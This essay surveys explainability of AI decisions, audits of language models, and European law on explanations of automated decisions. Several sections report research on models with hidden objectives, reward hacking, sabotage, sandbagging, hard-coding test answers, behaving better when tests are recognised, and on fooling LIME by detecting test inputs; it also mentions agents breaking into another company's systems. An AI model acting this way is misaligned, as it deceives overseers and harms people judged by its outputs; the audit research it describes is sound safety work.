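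Fleisher cites two findings that should worry anyone using these tools on prisoners. Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that different methods often disagree about which inputs mattered most to the same decision. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 that some methods can be deliberately fooled. LIME, for example, is vulnerable because it tests a system on artificial cases. A dishonest company could program its system to recognise those cases and apply a harmless rule to them, while scoring real prisoners by race. Fleisher concedes that successful uses of these methods may be rare for now, and argues only that they are possible in principle.

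An explanation can also predict a model's scores well but give the wrong reason for them. Rudin raised this objection to ProPublica's claim that COMPAS depends on race. Zerilli considers a similar case, in which an explanation attributes a high score to race although the model uses only age and criminal history. He calls the explanation misleading "in some measure" but still valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. It might alert people to a disparity, but it can't serve as a basis for judging Victor's score, because penalising people for their race calls for different objections and remedies than penalising them for old arrests.

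Zerilli could avoid this problem by being stricter about which cases an explanation must predict. Fleisher relies on an account of causation in which one thing causes another if changing only the first changes the second. If two prisoners differ only in race, the explanation based on race predicts different scores for them, but the network gives both the same score. The explanation therefore fails on this pair, even if it predicts well for the prisoners in the records.

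Fleisher also holds explanations to a stricter standard of truth than Zerilli does. A lender who cites low income as the reason for refusing an applicant gives a genuine justification only if income drove the decision. An explanation of the parole network may therefore leave out most of what happens inside it, as long as the reason it gives made a difference to the score.

### Which decisions need reasons

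*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that the duty to explain belongs to particular decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation if she hits her brother but not if she suddenly starts dancing, and he thinks it would be silly to demand that children be explicable in general. Requiring all AI to be explicable would be similarly misguided, because it would exclude useful systems whose mistakes do little harm. His example is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins says it cannot cause harm, because the operator could equally have missed any case it misses. But he also mentions a colleague's worry that operators may come to rely on it and overlook cases they would otherwise have caught.

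A refusal of parole needs reasons, but Robbins argues that to check a network's reasons, someone must already know which considerations are acceptable. Someone who knows that can write those considerations into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

The objection is weaker than it looks. A parole board may know that prior arrests are a legitimate consideration and race is not, without knowing how much weight arrests deserve or how they combine with age. Training can estimate both from records, and it doesn't have to produce a black box, since CORELS learned its three rules from data. People can also recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones, as they did with the snow. The objection is stronger against a network whose checkers will accept only a few familiar considerations combined in familiar ways, because a short rule list might do just as well.

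Robbins and Zerilli also have different readers in mind for explanations. Robbins wants them to go to the person who uses the system and can overrule it, since a loan officer can tell whether an applicant's ratio of debt to income was high enough to justify a refusal, but the applicant can't. Zerilli writes about the person affected by the decision, although he too says that judging a reason takes knowledge of the field. Victor would probably need a lawyer or an expert to make use of his explanation.

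### Whether complexity makes a network unexplainable

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a network is no harder to explain than a rule list, contrary to what everyone so far has assumed. They discuss an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. With four categories to choose from, it agreed with experts in 77% of test cases. On one classic account, an explanation is a valid deduction from laws and facts. The network's classification can be deduced from its weights and connections, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the most probable category wins. Adding premises makes such a deduction longer but no less valid. Erasmus and colleagues argue similarly for three other accounts, in which an explanation shows that the outcome was probable, traces its causes or describes a mechanism. In their view, complexity makes a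 network harder to understand but no less explainable.

For the parole network, they take the explanation to be the 23-minute calculation. Zerilli agrees that every network has a formal explanation of this sort, so they disagree with him mostly about the word "explanation". Their definition of interpretation is more helpful. They define it as turning one explanation into another that people can understand better, either exactly or approximately, and for one case or for all. On that definition, LIME gives an approximate interpretation of a single case.

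Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, replies that they left out an influential fifth account, by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In this account, a theory explains by deriving many kinds of facts from a few patterns of argument, as Newton's laws do for planets, projectiles and tides. Complexity matters a great deal in this account. Prasetya concludes that the mammogram network is not explainable in Kitcher's sense, because it deals with one narrow kind of fact and needs a huge number of premises.

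He allows for an exception if a smaller set of principles yields all the weights. The five waves that Nanda and colleagues found in the network that adds modulo 113 are a step in that direction, but the network covers too narrow a range of facts to satisfy Kitcher fully.

### Whether the system can mislead

Testing an explanation by prediction works only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. Zerilli assumes that it does, because he considers supervised systems "not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". This is plausible for the parole network, which after training turns 80 numbers into a score by a fixed calculation and has no information about who wants the score or why. But its owner may have deceptive motives, and the attack on LIME works just as well when the network inside the system has none.

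Supervised training does not separate safe systems from unsafe ones, since a language model's basic training also pairs inputs with correct answers, matching each stretch of text with the token that follows it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's standard tests, but some appeared when researchers suppressed its ability to recognise a test. Whether or not this counts as deception, an observer who attributed a harmless goal to the model would have predicted the test results correctly but might have been wrong about its behaviour elsewhere.

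Language models can also put their reasons into words, as officials do. Haiku said that it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59. This explanation is false, but it passes both of Zerilli's tests because it is brief and correctly predicts Haiku's answer to every sum that Haiku gets right. The error does little damage in arithmetic, because carrying the 1 is a good justification for 95. It could do a lot in a parole case, where a model might write that a prisoner's record made him high-risk when the real cause was his name. For many prisoners, the two reasons would predict the same score.

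Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) compares this to a person thinking aloud. The steps feed back into the model's reasoning, so they may reveal something about it. But Chalmers cites *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) as evidence that such text often gives false reasons for an answer. He also expects it to omit important parts of the model's internal processing. A reason that a model writes down therefore needs the same check as a reason from LIME. Someone has to change the stated factor and see whether the answer changes, then do the same with factors that the model didn't mention.

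### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Chalmers proposes looking inside AI systems for states that play the role of beliefs and goals, a project he calls propositional interpretability. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside", and a system might treat it as a belief, a goal or a supposition. Finding the active concepts is not enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

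His long-term aim is a "thought logging" program that would record a system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, an estimated probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also record which attitudes led to which.

Chalmers groups Dennett's approach with behaviourist ones, which infer beliefs from behaviour alone. Zerilli says that when people judge a decision, it doesn't matter whether an attributed belief corresponds to anything in the system, provided that it helps them predict the system's behaviour. Haiku's sums show why it can matter. A reliable log could separate the true reason from a false one that predicts equally well, and so repair the weakest part of Zerilli's argument. Explaining a network by its reasons was attractive because nobody had to look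 inside, but such a log would require white-box access and much research.

Researchers can already do a little of this with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect from a network's internal activity whether a proposition is true. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes on a network that plays the board game Othello to detect which squares held black or white tiles. When researchers change the activity so that it stands for a white tile instead of a black one, the network makes moves that suit a white tile, which suggests that it uses this information.

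Suppose race is not one of the parole network's 80 input variables. LIME cannot test its influence by changing it, but the network might still infer race from other variables and use it. A researcher might be able to find out with a probe trained to detect race from the activity of the four units in the last hidden layer, which determine the score. The researcher could then alter that activity and see whether the score changed. But with only four units, the same activity probably also carries information about age and criminal record, and it would be hard to change one without the others.

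A probe also requires someone to choose the proposition in advance and know in which cases it is true, so it can test a suspicion about race but would not reveal a reason nobody had thought of. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected features, but Chalmers points out that these mostly correspond to single concepts. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, just under half of the features seemed to have a recognisable meaning, as judged by Claude itself.

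None of these methods yet offers a clear way to identify goals, and Chalmers expects the project to take decades. This matters little for the parole network, because its designers gave it a trivial goal. But it is a serious problem for understanding a language model, since the same beliefs can lead to very different behaviour depending on the goal.

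## An audit of a language model with a hidden objective

The thought log that Chalmers hopes for may be decades away, so auditors must look for hidden goals with existing tools. Anthropic tested those tools in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of auditing tools.

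The objective was a kind of reward hacking, in which a model aims for whatever its training process scores highly instead of what its designers wanted. The two usually coincide, so most answers from such a model would look normal.

Researchers call this kind of exercise an auditing game. One group plants a fault and another looks for it, and afterwards everyone can see whether the auditors were right. Auditors of a commercial model have no known answer to check their findings against, so if they find nothing, nobody knows whether they missed something.

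The survey *AI Deception* (2025) sorts auditing methods by whether they examine the model's answers, its internal activity or its training data. Marks and colleagues introduced an unusual way of questioning a model by having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

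An active feature inside the model can suggest what the model is representing as it answers, and a search of the training data can suggest where a strange habit came from. But a feature may be active only because the text mentions a topic, and a suspicious document may have had no effect on the model. An auditor who finds either still has to test whether the model behaves as the evidence suggests.

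### Replaying the game with AI agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. To repeat the game, Anthropic built an AI agent that could chat with the model, inspect its features and search its training data by meaning. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

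Anthropic reports that feature inspection and the training-data search were both key to winning. In one of its examples, the agent suspected from the features that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

The researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so it may do worse on other models. The agent also struggled with things people don't, such as keeping track of a long investigation, so the tools that helped it may not be the ones that would help a human auditor most.

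### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Some copies flattered their users, others favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This produced 56 models.

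An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard because an auditor would still have to work out which of the ten to believe.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
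| Having it write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of its reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering its internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. The white-box tools helped only with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On those models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

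White-box tools can mislead an auditor. The adjustment for honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. At other times the agent had the right clue and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The model's features pointed to the format of inputs and outputs in programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

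Features did help with a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with features. But it succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two black-box tools that used generated prompts. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's staff. When the agent had that model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

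These results don't show that looking inside a model is useless, because part of the difference between the tools may come from how much work went into each. The black-box tools were no better than chat until a second language model generated many varied prompts for them, whereas the tools for reading features ran on 50 generic prompts. The agent also had no access to the training data, which had been key in Anthropic's game.

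*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) calls a method black-box if it only feeds text to a model and reads the output. Some of these methods need access that ordinary users don't have, such as the ability to have the model finish a user's message. An auditor limited to a public chat window would be in the same position as the agent that succeeded 35.5% of the time.

### Saboteurs and models that underperform

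Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work inside the company, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless models. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

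The agent's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but summaries and averages over thousands of conversations hid this evidence. The auditor found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores, and nobody looked inside the models.

The saboteurs were easier to detect because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide what they were doing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their collaborators, studied a harder case, in which models deliberately do worse on tests than they could. This might lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

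The auditors had 160 working hours to examine five models, two of which were underperforming. They classified one correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, with the option to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, which was still slightly worse than guessing. Probes that read internal activity worked better than questioning the models, but they also raised false alarms. With so few models and a single team of auditors, the experiment can't show how often such methods fail in general.

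White-box methods have not consistently beaten black-box ones. Questioning was enough to catch models that didn't try to hide, and it also worked best on AuditBench, while probes did better on models that underperformed on purpose. Auditors of a real model don't know which kind of fault to expect, so they have reason to want several kinds of access.

### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor can prove that a fathomable system doesn't have a particular fault. For the three-rule list, the auditor can do this by checking that none of the twelve cells has it.

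In an intelligible system, an auditor can check every part but must still find out how the parts combine. In a random forest, for example, several trees may each look reasonable but be harmful in combination. A solver can sometimes rule this out for every possible input, if the auditor knows which question to ask.

An auditor of a language model has samples of its behaviour and a partial view of its internal activity. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000. An auditor who reads 2,100 randomly chosen conversations, about as many as Treutlein and colleagues generated for each model, has an 81% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Finding no fault in 2,100 conversations shows, with 95% confidence, only that the model misbehaves in at most about one in 700. If the model has a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 1,400 bad ones.

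Even this limit applies only if the audited conversations resemble those the model will have in use. Auditors usually search for faults instead of sampling at random, which makes them more likely to find one but leaves them without a meaningful error rate if they don't. Someone who never claimed to work at Anthropic could talk to the flattering AuditBench model for years without seeing its hidden behaviour. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

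No number of good conversations can show that a model has no faults, though a single conversation in which it disables a safety monitor is enough to show that it has one. Looking inside the model is of limited help, because researchers can miss a mechanism if their substitute for the network has no feature for it. This may have happened with about half of Haiku's rhymes. Theoretical results also show that some hidden behaviours can escape inspection.

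An auditor who finds nothing can still say something useful by reporting how often the same methods find planted faults. Treutlein and colleagues do this when they conclude that their audit would probably catch a model that sabotaged Anthropic openly, though they don't claim it would catch one that hid its sabotage.

### The case for deeper access

In January 2024, most outside audits of leading models relied on asking the models questions and reading their answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not good enough, and compared it to evaluating software without being able to read or change its code.

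Their main reason is that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, so their results depend on their guesses. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying problem in place. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. An outsider also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that screens its output. The difference matters because a model that is safe only because of the filter becomes dangerous if someone removes it.

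White-box access lets auditors search for faults more efficiently. They can compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and use them to search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. They can also retrain a copy of the model to check for dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. Taylor and colleagues' auditors identified one more underperforming model when they could do this.

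Casper and colleagues add a category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how a company built and uses a model, including the training data, code and results of internal tests. Auditors can use it to trace a fault to its source or decide what to test next. The distinction helps readers interpret Anthropic's auditing game, where the agent relied on both features and training data. A company could provide either without the other, so readers need to know which kinds of access an auditor had, not just that it was "deep". Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods.

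AuditBench weakens one part of their case, since its agent often did worse with white-box tools than without them. But an auditor with white-box access can still question the model and ignore a tool that proves misleading. The experiments cast doubt on whether current tools justify the cost and risk of deeper access more than they support the view that black-box access is enough.

### Cost, secrecy and security

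*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Its results also describe what the system does, which not every explanation of a network's internal activity achieves. This is an advantage for the inputs an auditor has tried, provided that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Auditors can't assume that it does, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test. The paper also asks which situations require deeper access.

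Companies have an interest in limiting auditors' access to their models. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union about AI rules, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. But secrecy can also protect the public, because anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the company's safeguards.

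Casper and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this risk. A company could let auditors run any analysis on its own computers without letting them copy the parameters, or have them work in a secure room, legally bound to confidentiality. These measures protect the model better than they protect trade secrets, which an auditor may have to learn to judge a risk. Reuters reports in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that this overlap between trade secrets and what auditors need to know has led to disputes over what evaluators may publish.

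Deeper access also takes more work to use. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for outside evaluation, according to their announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

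### What rules and pledges provide

Casper and colleagues observed in 2024 that calls for audits often didn't specify what access auditors should have. Some rules cover only outcomes, such as New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, so companies no longer have sole control over who examines their models.

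Most of the recent expansion in access is voluntary. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic had already promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee-like access".

Anthropic gave such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction.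 Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs permission to publish.

METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. The researchers who traced how Haiku adds numbers had to know its architecture, including how its layers and attention fit together. An evaluator without that information would find it hard to repeat or check their analysis.

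OpenAI announced its own programme in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, assessors may get model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data and discussions with staff, among other things, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This combines white-box and outside-the-box access, but each assessor gets only part of it. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from the Apollo team on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which employees the team may speak to.

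Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. She says that talking to employees helps outsiders discover what they have overlooked, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story that Boise State Public Radio carried. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and considers the assessors credible, but says the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo has at least secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work, as it notes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), so readers of its reports will be able to judge how far to trust a clean result, as Casper and colleagues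 asked.

These pledges govern what evaluators may see, but they don't commit a company to withholding a model until someone can explain how it works. Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire comes closest to providing such an explanation, since it will use interpretability tools to study models during training and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

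## A refused telephone contract and the law on explanation

In the European Union, a person refused by an automated decision can demand an explanation, a right that voluntary pledges to outside evaluators don't give them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice decided what the explanation must contain.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the Court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The agency went to court, claiming that its trade secrets excused it from telling her anything more.

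The agency had given CK little useful information. It had sent her a score and said that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. The score indicated very good credit standing, although the assessment used against her had found the opposite. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency disclosed nothing new, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and in 2022 the administrative court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice how much she was entitled to know.

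Even a true statement that the weights are equal can be useless. Suppose an agency gives an applicant, Lena, between 0 and 10 points each for her age, her district and her time at her current address. It averages the three scores and refuses anyone below 6. Lena gets 8, 7 and 2, an average of 5.7. The formula is simple, but she can't tell why she was refused unless she also knows that the agency gives 2 points for less than two years at an address and 5 points for two years or more.

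An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. He also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

### An explanation short enough to use

The Court held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Legal scholars had disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation, as Babic and Cohen (2023) note in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*.

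The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right. Under the GDPR, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can give their point of view and contest the result, but they can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons. The GDPR also requires information to be concise and "intelligible", which here describes the explanation, not the system. The Court concluded that a company can't meet its duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise or clear enough. The company has to explain its procedure so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

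The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept, for example, an account of how far the result would have changed with different data. The agency could tell Lena that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years.

The Court therefore rejected a purely formal explanation, in Leslie's sense, as enough for the person affected. The 23-minute calculation that Erasmus and colleagues would accept as an explanation of the parole network would not satisfy the Court. A short formula might, since the Court objected only to complex ones, and the three CORELS rules are already about as concise as an explanation can be. The Court did not object to a company also sending the formula, which CK's lawyer or an expert might want.

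### Whether the company must understand its own system

The Court also held that complexity does not relieve a company of the duty to explain. It did not say how well the company must understand its system, which depends on the kind of explanation the company gives.

The agency can tell Lena what would have changed her result just by editing one entry in her file and running the program again. It could do the same with a network of a billion parameters that none of its staff understood, so a merely tractable system is enough for this purpose.

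The words "actually applied" are more demanding because they require a faithful explanation. If the agency attributed Lena's score to her address when it depended on her age, it would break the rule even if the explanation predicted most applicants' scores correctly. With an additive model, the company can read the true contributions from the graphs. With a network, it can test one change at a time, but it may miss facts that matter only in combination. The Court didn't discuss LIME or any other post hoc method.

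If the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment differed from the score sent to CK, CK's agency must also explain the difference. It can't do that by querying a system from outside if it doesn't know which procedure produced which result.

The ruling therefore puts the risk on the company, though it doesn't require a particular grade of system. A lender that can't find the true reasons for its decisions has in effect chosen a system that it can't lawfully let decide alone.

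### Trade secrets go to a judge

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law rules out such a blanket exception because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert requested.

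CK may therefore never see the formula, but a judge can compare it with the explanation the agency gave her, which seems to have been false. A similar arrangement could settle whether COMPAS uses race. The judge would probably need an expert, as the Vienna court did, and the expert's job would be much easier with a formula than with a network.

### France: no decision by algorithm alone unless the authority can explain it

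Courts have been stricter with public authorities. In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, approved a law allowing authorities to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. Members of parliament had objected that a self-learning algorithm could change its own rules, so the authority would not know which rules it had applied.

The Council answered in decision 2018-765 DC that the authority must have enough command of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person "in detail" how the algorithm handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore can't be the only basis for a decision. The same is true if the authority can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. In Luxembourg a judge weighs secrecy against the person's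 right to know, but in France an authority that needs secrecy can't decide by algorithm alone. Anyone who appeals to the authority is also entitled to a decision that doesn't rest only on the algorithm.

A network whose parameters stay fixed after training doesn't revise its own rules, so it would pass that part of the test. It is more likely to fail because nobody can explain in detail how it treated a particular person. French regulations require an authority to disclose certain information on request, including the data, the operations performed, and the parameters and any weights applied to the person's situation. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, repeats this list. An authority using an additive model can provide all this in a useful form. If it used the parole network, it could comply with the wording by handing over all 1,364 weights without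 explaining the decision.

The Council's bar applies only to decisions made by an algorithm alone. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) concerns a ruling on the algorithms that universities use to help sort applicants. The Council allowed universities to keep the algorithms themselves confidential, partly because the law didn't let an algorithm decide alone. But after admissions close, each university must publish its criteria and say how far it used algorithms.

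### A benefits score with published weights

A dispute over French family benefits shows how many cases can fall outside that bar. The national family benefits fund, CNAF, uses an algorithm to score households by their risk of overpayment, and a human inspector then decides whether to check them. According to Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* (2026), the system accounted for less than 1% of the fund's 31.5 million checks in 2024, which could still be nearly 315,000 checks.

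The digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations challenged the system in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Getting access to the algorithm had already taken a long time. Bastien Le Querrec, a lawyer at the association, recounts in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* that CNAF refused to release its code, arguing that this would help fraudsters. The commission on access to public documents accepted that argument for the current version but not for old ones. In 2023 CNAF released versions from 2011 and 2014 with some criteria blacked out. The association ran simulations with these versions and found that a household's score rose as it met more criteria linked to poverty.

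In January 2026 CNAF published the code of a new model, including its variables and weights. CNAF says the model does not use nationality, sex or exact address. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* (2026) reports that receiving income support or the in-work benefit still raises a household's score, all else being equal. CNAF replies that these benefits depend on income that people declare every three months, so errors are more common. La Quadrature du Net objects that CNAF has not released the training data, and that nobody can check without it whether the model reproduces or amplifies social bias.

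The objection is partly right. Anyone can see from the weights alone that income support raises the score. But the weights don't show how many poor households the system selects, how often it selects them wrongly, or whether errors are common enough to justify the weight. Someone can therefore inspect each part of a model and still need outside data to judge its fairness.

The published model is also a later version than the 2018 model CNAF was using when it made the contested decision, so an explanation of it can't show what the earlier model did. La Quadrature du Net (2026) says in its observations to the court that it asked for the 2018 model in January and had received no answer.

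By early 2026, 25 organisations had joined the case. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* reports that France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, found that a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems established". The applicants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice. That court held in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. Whether that reasoning covers CNAF may depend on how often its inspectors reject the algorithm's suggestions.

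### Italy: teachers sent across the country

The Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, demanded more openness in two 2019 judgments. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. It sent some long-serving teachers hundreds of kilometres from home to areas they had not requested, while others with less seniority got the posts they wanted.

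In April 2019, in judgment 2270, the Council of State ruled for the teachers. No one could understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, and the court held that this was enough to invalidate the procedure. The public must be able to know who designed an algorithm, how they developed it, what data it uses and what priorities it follows. A technical formula must come with an explanation that translates it into the legal rule behind it, so that judges and citizens can understand it.

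Nicotra and Varone (2019) contrast this judgment with a stricter view, that the size and complexity of a procedure may not justify handing it to an impersonal mechanism that can't assess individual cases. The Council of State was more open to automation. In December, it added in judgment 8472 that a person must be able to check and overrule the algorithm's decision, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It also held that companies supplying such tools to the state accept the transparency that comes with public power, so they can't rely on commercial secrecy.

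It was realistic to demand full knowability because programmers had written the ministry's rules. A person with the right skills can read such a program from start to finish and match each instruction to a legal rule. Nobody can do this with a large trained network, whose weights don't correspond to legal rules. Taken literally, the Italian test would exclude merely tractable systems from such decisions, as well as a forest whose trees are readable but whose combined rule nobody has worked out.

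The Council of State repeated its principles in 2020, and Italy wrote them into its public procurement code in 2023. The code requires authorities to have the source code and documentation of the systems they use. But it entitles bidders only to "meaningful information" about the logic of an automated decision, which is close to the GDPR's wording. Since the Court of Justice reads that phrase as requiring a concise explanation, a bidder who relies on the procurement code alone may get less than the teachers were promised.

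### What the EU AI Act means by "interpret" and "understand"

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems as well as decisions. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Lena's three-part average might therefore fall outside the Act if an employee had chosen the points by hand, but the GDPR would still apply.

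Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisations using it to "interpret" its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain the output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to "understand" its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools. They must also be able to disregard or override the output.

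Neither article requires anyone to understand the calculation. A bank employee could know that a score of 40 means a 6% risk of default, and that the system is unreliable for the self-employed, without knowing how it calculates any score. A provider can learn such facts from testing, so a merely tractable system can comply. Article 14 would be harder to satisfy if the system's faults appeared only in rare situations that nobody had tested.

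Article 86 lets a person ask an organisation for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the organisation based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision seriously affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It includes decisions in which a human takes part, which the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not cover. But the main elements of a decision don't necessarily explain how the system produced its output. A bank might say that it refused a loan because of a low score and a short employment history, and leave the score unexplained. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

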